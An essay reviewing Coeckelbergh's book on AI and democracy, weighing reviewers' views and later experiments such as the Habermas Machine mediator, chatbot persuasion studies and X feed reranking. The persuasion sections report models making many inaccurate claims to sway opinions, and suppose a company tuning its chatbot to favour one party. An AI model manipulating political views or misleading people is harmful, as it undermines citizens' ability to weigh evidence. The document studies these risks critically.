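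The larger proposal is a "new Renaissance" in education and culture. Coeckelbergh associates it with digital humanism, which aims to shape digital technology around human values and flourishing. Schools and the governments that fund them would have to carry out most of this proposal. The classical humanists taught people to read texts critically, and he wants schools to teach people to deal critically with technology as well. This is his main answer to the loss of epistemic agency. If Claire, the woman who grew up among white supremacists, had learned to ask what explains a statistic, she might have looked beyond the figure that seemed to confirm her racism.

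The 2024 paper draws on John Dewey, the American philosopher of democracy and education, and proposes duties for citizens as well as education. Coeckelbergh thinks present policy treats citizens as consumers of democracy, who receive rights and benefits without having to contribute. He argues that they should also contribute through how they use AI, and suggests that hacker communities could set an example by using AI tools differently on social media. He wants the state to give up the idea that schools must be neutral about the common good.

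The last demand invites the objection that governments will teach children their own politics. Coeckelbergh replies that education should be actively pluralist, so that pupils discuss different views of the common good and learn from people they disagree with. This describes a good school, but it offers little protection under an authoritarian government, where it matters most, because that government would write the curriculum too. Education is also slow. A child who starts school at six in 2026 won't be able to vote until 2038, and companies will keep developing AI in the meantime.

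### Communication and the common good

Chapter 8 presents the common good as the purpose of these proposals. Coeckelbergh starts from Plato and Aristotle and also discusses Aquinas and Machiavelli. In the 2024 paper, he takes from Aristotle the idea that the common good is a flourishing community in which people can live good lives, and from Dewey the idea that people create it by communicating. A common world, roughly the things people share and can talk about together, links communication to the common good.

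Suppose a town is considering closing a street to cars. A shopkeeper opposes it and a parent supports it. A poll would count one vote each way. If they talk, the shopkeeper learns that children cross there on the way to school, and the parent learns that the shop gets its deliveries in the morning. They may still disagree, but they now share the same facts about the street and can ask what would be good for the town. They might settle on closing it only in the afternoon, which neither had thought of. Without the conversation, "the common good" could only mean the sum of their two private preferences.

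This explains why Coeckelbergh minds so much that algorithms give each person a separate feed. It is also the basis for his view of what AI for democracy should do. Ahn quotes him as writing that AI should help people "build a common world, develop common sense, and work towards the common good" (p. 87). Chatbots might moderate discussions, counter misinformation and show people views they wouldn't otherwise meet.

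Ahn worries about what this would do to individual liberty. Some people would rather watch dance videos alone than build a common world. Coeckelbergh regards platforms such as TikTok as harmful because they isolate people, but he prefers regulation and better design to bans, which leaves people free to use the platform. But design can also be manipulative if somebody quietly adjusts a feed to make its users more public-spirited. Users could accept a change they know about and can switch off, but the people who most need it may then switch it off. Coeckelbergh defers the general question of how the common good relates to individual rights in his 2024 paper, so the objection is only partly answered.

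### A test of AI for democracy

Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, have tested an AI mediator for group discussions. They published the results in *Science* in 2024 and called their system the Habermas Machine. It works as follows:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
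2. One language model writes a number of candidate statements, for example 32, that try to express what the group has in common.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and the system combines these predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election.
4. The members rank the best candidates themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system writes revised statements, and the members vote again.

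A round on one question took about 15 minutes. According to Harvard Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, the researchers recruited 5,734 people in the UK, and participants preferred the AI's statements to human-written ones 56% of the time. Disagreement fell in groups that used the mediator but not in groups that discussed without one. The results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people selected to match the UK population.

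A 56% preference is a modest win, and the human statements came from people playing the part of mediator. Speed may be the more important result, since the machine took seconds and the people took minutes. The researchers' follow-up, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), says that the machine's first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion, and that its revised ones gave the minority extra weight. But according to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), Tessler said at a 2025 event that opinion shifts were small and that deeply entrenched issues remained largely unaffected. This limits the machine's value to a democracy, which would most want a mediator for entrenched issues.

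The participants also never talked to one another; they only exchanged text with the machine. At the same event, José Luis Martí of Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona asked whether this was deliberation or only a way of finding existing agreement. Tessler conceded that the method is "minimally deliberative". In the example of the street, the machine might well have proposed closing it only in the afternoon, which would have given the shopkeeper and the parent a compromise without their meeting. That would be much less than a common world by the standard of chapter 8.

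*Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), a blog post about an article in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, reports that Habermas thought the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using his name for promotion. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes a related criticism by a scholar named Volpe, who argues that Habermas never wanted people to organize deliberation around reaching consensus. A system that searches for the statement most people will endorse organizes deliberation in this way. The follow-up paper replies that common ground can include an agreed list of disagreements, though the original experiment aimed at statements of shared views.

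Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised another criticism in a May 2025 letter to *Science*, about how perceived objectivity affects people's acceptance of the machine's statements. MINT's *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes* summarizes the letter as saying that people may trust the system because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method. If so, the system succeeds partly because people give machines the undeserved authority that Coeckelbergh warns about. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that some groups, by contrast, are much less willing to accept AI mediation.

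In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) object to the whole approach because they think it makes political conflicts look like technical problems and bypasses the organizations, such as parties and unions, that normally stand between citizens and governments. Their objection doesn't rule out the use suggested in the follow-up paper, where a human mediator drafts statements with the system's help and people then meet and argue about them.

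The researchers want to scale up the method. A thousand residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would look for agreement at each table, then among groups of ten tables, then among those groups. Nobody has shown that the final statement would be interesting. People might also exaggerate their opinions to influence the statement once a real decision depended on it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* leaves open who should train and run such a system. That question must matter to Coeckelbergh, because a company that mediated a whole city's discussions would have more power over its politics than one that only sold advertisements there.

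## What did reviewers say, and does later evidence support the diagnosis?

Most reviewers liked the book, though for different reasons. Javadi called it "illuminating" and thought its main innovation was its proposed solution, which draws on a more republican idea of democracy and a broader view of what is political about technology. Pieper also preferred the constructive half, and praised its vision of a "quiet revolution" in which people reshape AI to strengthen democracy. Ahn, whose review Coeckelbergh hosts on his website, was more impressed by the diagnosis because it examines AI's effects on deliberation, community and epistemic agency, not only on privacy or automation. Even Bentz, the most critical of the four, liked the history and the argument that AI isn't neutral, and thought the discussion of the common good was particularly strong.

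Coeckelbergh's website lists four more reviews, by Noveck in *Reboot Democracy*, Billesbach in *Constellations*, and Gill and Jaén and Ungureanu in *AI & Society*.

### Politics, tone and definitions

Bentz's sharpest complaint is that the book is politically one-sided. He writes that it treats Donald Trump, Viktor Orbán and Giorgia Meloni as bogeymen. He also dislikes its buzzwords, its remarks on American guns and Brexit, and its praise for the "open society" and critical theory. He even counts the call to democratize AI as a sign of left-wing sympathies.

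That last point seems wrong, since a conservative can also object to a few firms in California deciding what people read. Coeckelbergh's main arguments don't depend on who is in office either. A government that can search everyone's messages at will dominates its citizens whether it is on the left or the right. But he wants people who disagree to build a common world, and his choice of villains may still make a reader who voted for Meloni feel excluded. It also makes the proposal to have AI shield democracy from populists look worse.

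The thin definition of AI, which Bentz also criticizes, makes the diagnosis harder to test. The program that ranks posts on X and a chatbot that argues with you about immigration both use machine learning, but evidence that one changes people's minds isn't evidence that the other does.

Ahn thinks the book avoids fatalism, and Rudolphina introduced its interview with Coeckelbergh by saying that he sees no need for "doom-thinking". The phrase is the magazine's and refers to the future of democracy, so it doesn't show what he thinks about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

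Pieper's main and more serious objection is that the book lacks the detailed case studies, data and policy analysis that would show how AI erodes real democracies. The book does include cases, such as COMPAS and Cambridge Analytica, but they show only that something happened once, not how often it happens or how much difference it makes. In fairness, Coeckelbergh finished the book in 2023, before researchers had run most of the experiments he would have needed.

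### Chatbots that argue about politics

The first claim to check is that AI can manipulate citizens' political beliefs. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side. Compared with a control group, the average chat moved opinions by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that a model with all the most persuasive settings would move them by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, one of the models, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

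These are large effects, but microtargeting contributed little to them. In Coeckelbergh's account of Cambridge Analytica, the danger comes from knowing what sort of person the voter is. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of giving the models such knowledge, which included participants' age, party and explanations of their views. This added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. Models were more persuasive when they made many factual claims. Those instructed to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as they could.

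However, only 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall. For the newer version of GPT-4o, accuracy was 62% when it was told to use information and 78% when it was given other instructions. In the most persuasive settings, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of those were inaccurate. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. Making many claims seems to persuade people, but models that make more claims also get a larger share of them wrong.

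A 9-point shift isn't by itself manipulation or a loss of epistemic agency, since deliberative democrats want citizens to change their minds after hearing evidence. But people do lose epistemic agency if they can't weigh what they hear. Nobody can check 22 claims in nine minutes, and participants had no way of telling which six or seven were false. This supports Coeckelbergh's worry about knowledge more strongly than his worry about hidden targeting.

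A second group of researchers, Lin and colleagues, studied the choice between candidates, which people might care about more than a policy question. They published their experiments in *Nature* in December 2025. According to Nature Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans said before the 2024 presidential election how likely they were to vote for Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of them. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 or 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect lasted a month. The researchers found similar effects in Canada and Poland. The effect was above ten points in Massachusetts, where the question was whether to legalize psychedelic drugs, probably because few people had already made up their minds about psychedelics,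 while most Americans had about Trump.

Accuracy was a problem here too. The chatbots had instructions to stick to facts, and most of their claims were true, but in all three countries those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. If a democracy relies on chatbots for information, voters on one side may get worse information than voters on the other, without anyone planning it.

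The models look more capable in two later papers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but AI still moved people's opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. Forty-three of the debaters returned after coaching that let them practise against the AI, and they were still 4.1 points behind.

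The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. I think this is the most worrying result for deliberative democracy, because the side that can say more wins even if its arguments are no better. It also suggests giving every speaker the same amount of time, as town meetings have long done.

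In the other paper, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can change what people do. They asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions, with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A short conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the conversations that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

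That complicates the argument about epistemic agency. A campaign could use AI to change an election result without changing anyone's beliefs, by getting its own supporters to vote. Many people would call that participation, and it is hard to see how it undermines democracy unless only one side can afford it.

### From an experiment to an election

None of this shows that AI has changed the result of an election. The experiments measured opinions, stated voting intentions, signatures and donations, and a small rise in support often changes no votes. Somebody whose support for Harris rises from 30 to 33 out of 100 will probably still vote for Trump. Researchers also paid people to take part, and participants in the candidate experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Vargiu and Nai point out that in a real campaign people hear competing messages and can ignore a chatbot.

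Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to account for the problem of attention. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, they compared chatbots with campaign-style videos, including real campaign advertisements, and found the two about equally persuasive. They then estimated that reaching and persuading voters would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter with a chatbot, and $100 with traditional methods. However, a campaign can buy more television time much more easily than it can get another million people to chat with its bot. The researchers concluded that chatbots probably weren't yet a substantial threat to democratic societies.

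They used models from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well be more persuasive. But getting people to talk to a more persuasive model is still a problem, so their main point holds.

Campaigns still have to find an audience, but a company that already runs a popular chatbot has one. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 paper on expert persuaders that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If such a company adjusted its model to favour one party, it would reach an enormous audience without buying advertisements. The experiments don't show that any company has done this, but they strengthen Coeckelbergh's argument about power because they suggest that the ability to do it would be valuable.

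### Feeds and hostility

Evidence on the second claim, that social media algorithms isolate and divide people, is mixed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 election campaign, and reported it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025). Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. After three days without changes, a language model began scoring political posts for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, social distrust and support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved posts with at least four of these features down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others.

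In the one-week experiment, participants who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to roughly three years of the rise in American partisan hostility. The warming effect is uncertain, as the data are compatible with anything from 0.15 to about 4 degrees, and it required a 91% reduction in exposure to the posts. The final survey came a day after the experiment, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasted.

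The same paper describes earlier experiments conducted during the 2020 US election. Researchers changed how much people on Facebook and Instagram saw from politically like-minded sources, or showed them the newest posts first instead of using the algorithm's ranking. They found no evidence that either change affected polarization or political attitudes.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the 2020 experiments tested something close to the idea of an epistemic bubble, while the experiment on X tested whether hostile posts make people hostile. So far, the evidence supports Coeckelbergh's claim about fraternity better than his claim about bubbles. One of his remedies is for developers to show people a wider range of views, but according to Piccardi and colleagues, experiments that showed people more from the other party have sometimes reduced polarization and sometimes increased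 it. The effect probably depends on whether people see the other side's best arguments or its insults.

Coeckelbergh could fairly reply that such experiments are too small to test his view. If algorithms have changed the whole public sphere, then fixing one person's feed for a week may show no effect, because that person is still surrounded by the same politicians, newspapers and relatives. That would explain why the experiments might miss an effect, but he would still need evidence that there is one.

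AI was also part of the remedy in the experiment on X, since a language model picked out the hostile posts. This is an example of AI for democracy, and most participants didn't notice that it had affected their experience. It would need better safeguards outside a study that people had consented to. One of the eight features was support for undemocratic candidates, and whoever decides which candidates those are would have considerable influence over an election. Bentz's complaint about Trump, Orbán and Meloni matters much more when a program has to act on a list of undemocratic candidates.

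### Elections and the power of companies

Javadi reviewed the book in mid-2024, a year when about half the world's population had an election. Javadi mentioned reports that people had misused AI in campaigns in India and the United States, and expected more trouble in the second half of the year. Such reports are evidence that people tried to influence elections, but showing that they succeeded would require estimating how many people voted differently because of the material.

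*AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that with the 2024 elections over, attention should turn to three slower dangers. Efforts to replace political communication with AI may erode representative democracy, AI may help concentrate wealth and power until only the façade of democracy remains, and economic trends in technology and the media may further weaken sources of trustworthy information. All three resemble worries in Coeckelbergh's book. As predictions, they support his claim that AI risks undermining democracy but don't show whether it is doing so now.

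The prediction about concentrated power is difficult to test because a company's size alone is little evidence of political power. A supermarket chain can be enormous without having much say over who governs. Large companies do have more money for lobbying, and governments may hesitate to upset a big employer, but showing political power requires finding decisions that went the company's way and would otherwise have gone differently. For example, the EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk AI would be evidence if lobbying caused it, but not if regulators just needed more time.

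For republicans, the important question is whether a company could change what millions of people read without anyone being able to stop it. The company's number of users is better evidence about that than its stock market value. What the law forbids and how easily users can leave also matter.

The persuasion experiments show that big companies have no monopoly on persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model that anybody can download, and trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of its possible replies. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from 2024. The result makes propagandists with small budgets a greater concern and monopolies a slightly smaller one, though big companies still have the audiences.

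Ahn thinks Coeckelbergh's concerns look "strikingly prescient" because Elon Musk became an unelected adviser to Trump after the book came out. Musk's role is a good example of a technology owner gaining political influence. But he made most of his fortune from cars and rockets, and an elected president chose to listen to him, so the case is better evidence about the political power of rich people than about AI.

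### More hopeful books

Later authors have given more space to how AI could help democracy. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders's *Rewiring Democracy* (2025) describes uses of AI throughout the democratic system, from helping citizens gain power to assisting in court cases. *Rewiring Democracy (But Not Too Much)*, a review of the book, praises its many detailed examples but calls it a missed opportunity because it doesn't engage with many of the larger ways AI might affect democracy. Pieper makes nearly the opposite objection to Coeckelbergh, that he says plenty about the larger picture but gives too few examples.

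Noveck, who reviewed Coeckelbergh's book and worked on technology and government reform in the Obama administration, argues in *Reboot* (2026) that AI could strengthen democracy as much as harm it, and that people should use it to build institutions that work better. According to Kirkus Reviews, she also warns of AI's possible harms, so she and Coeckelbergh differ less about the dangers than their titles suggest. They differ more clearly in how they think about democracy. Noveck complains that people have stopped treating it as a "solvable problem". Coeckelbergh would probably resist that description, because he thinks citizens have to keep working out together what they want, and even very good institutions couldn't finish that work for them.
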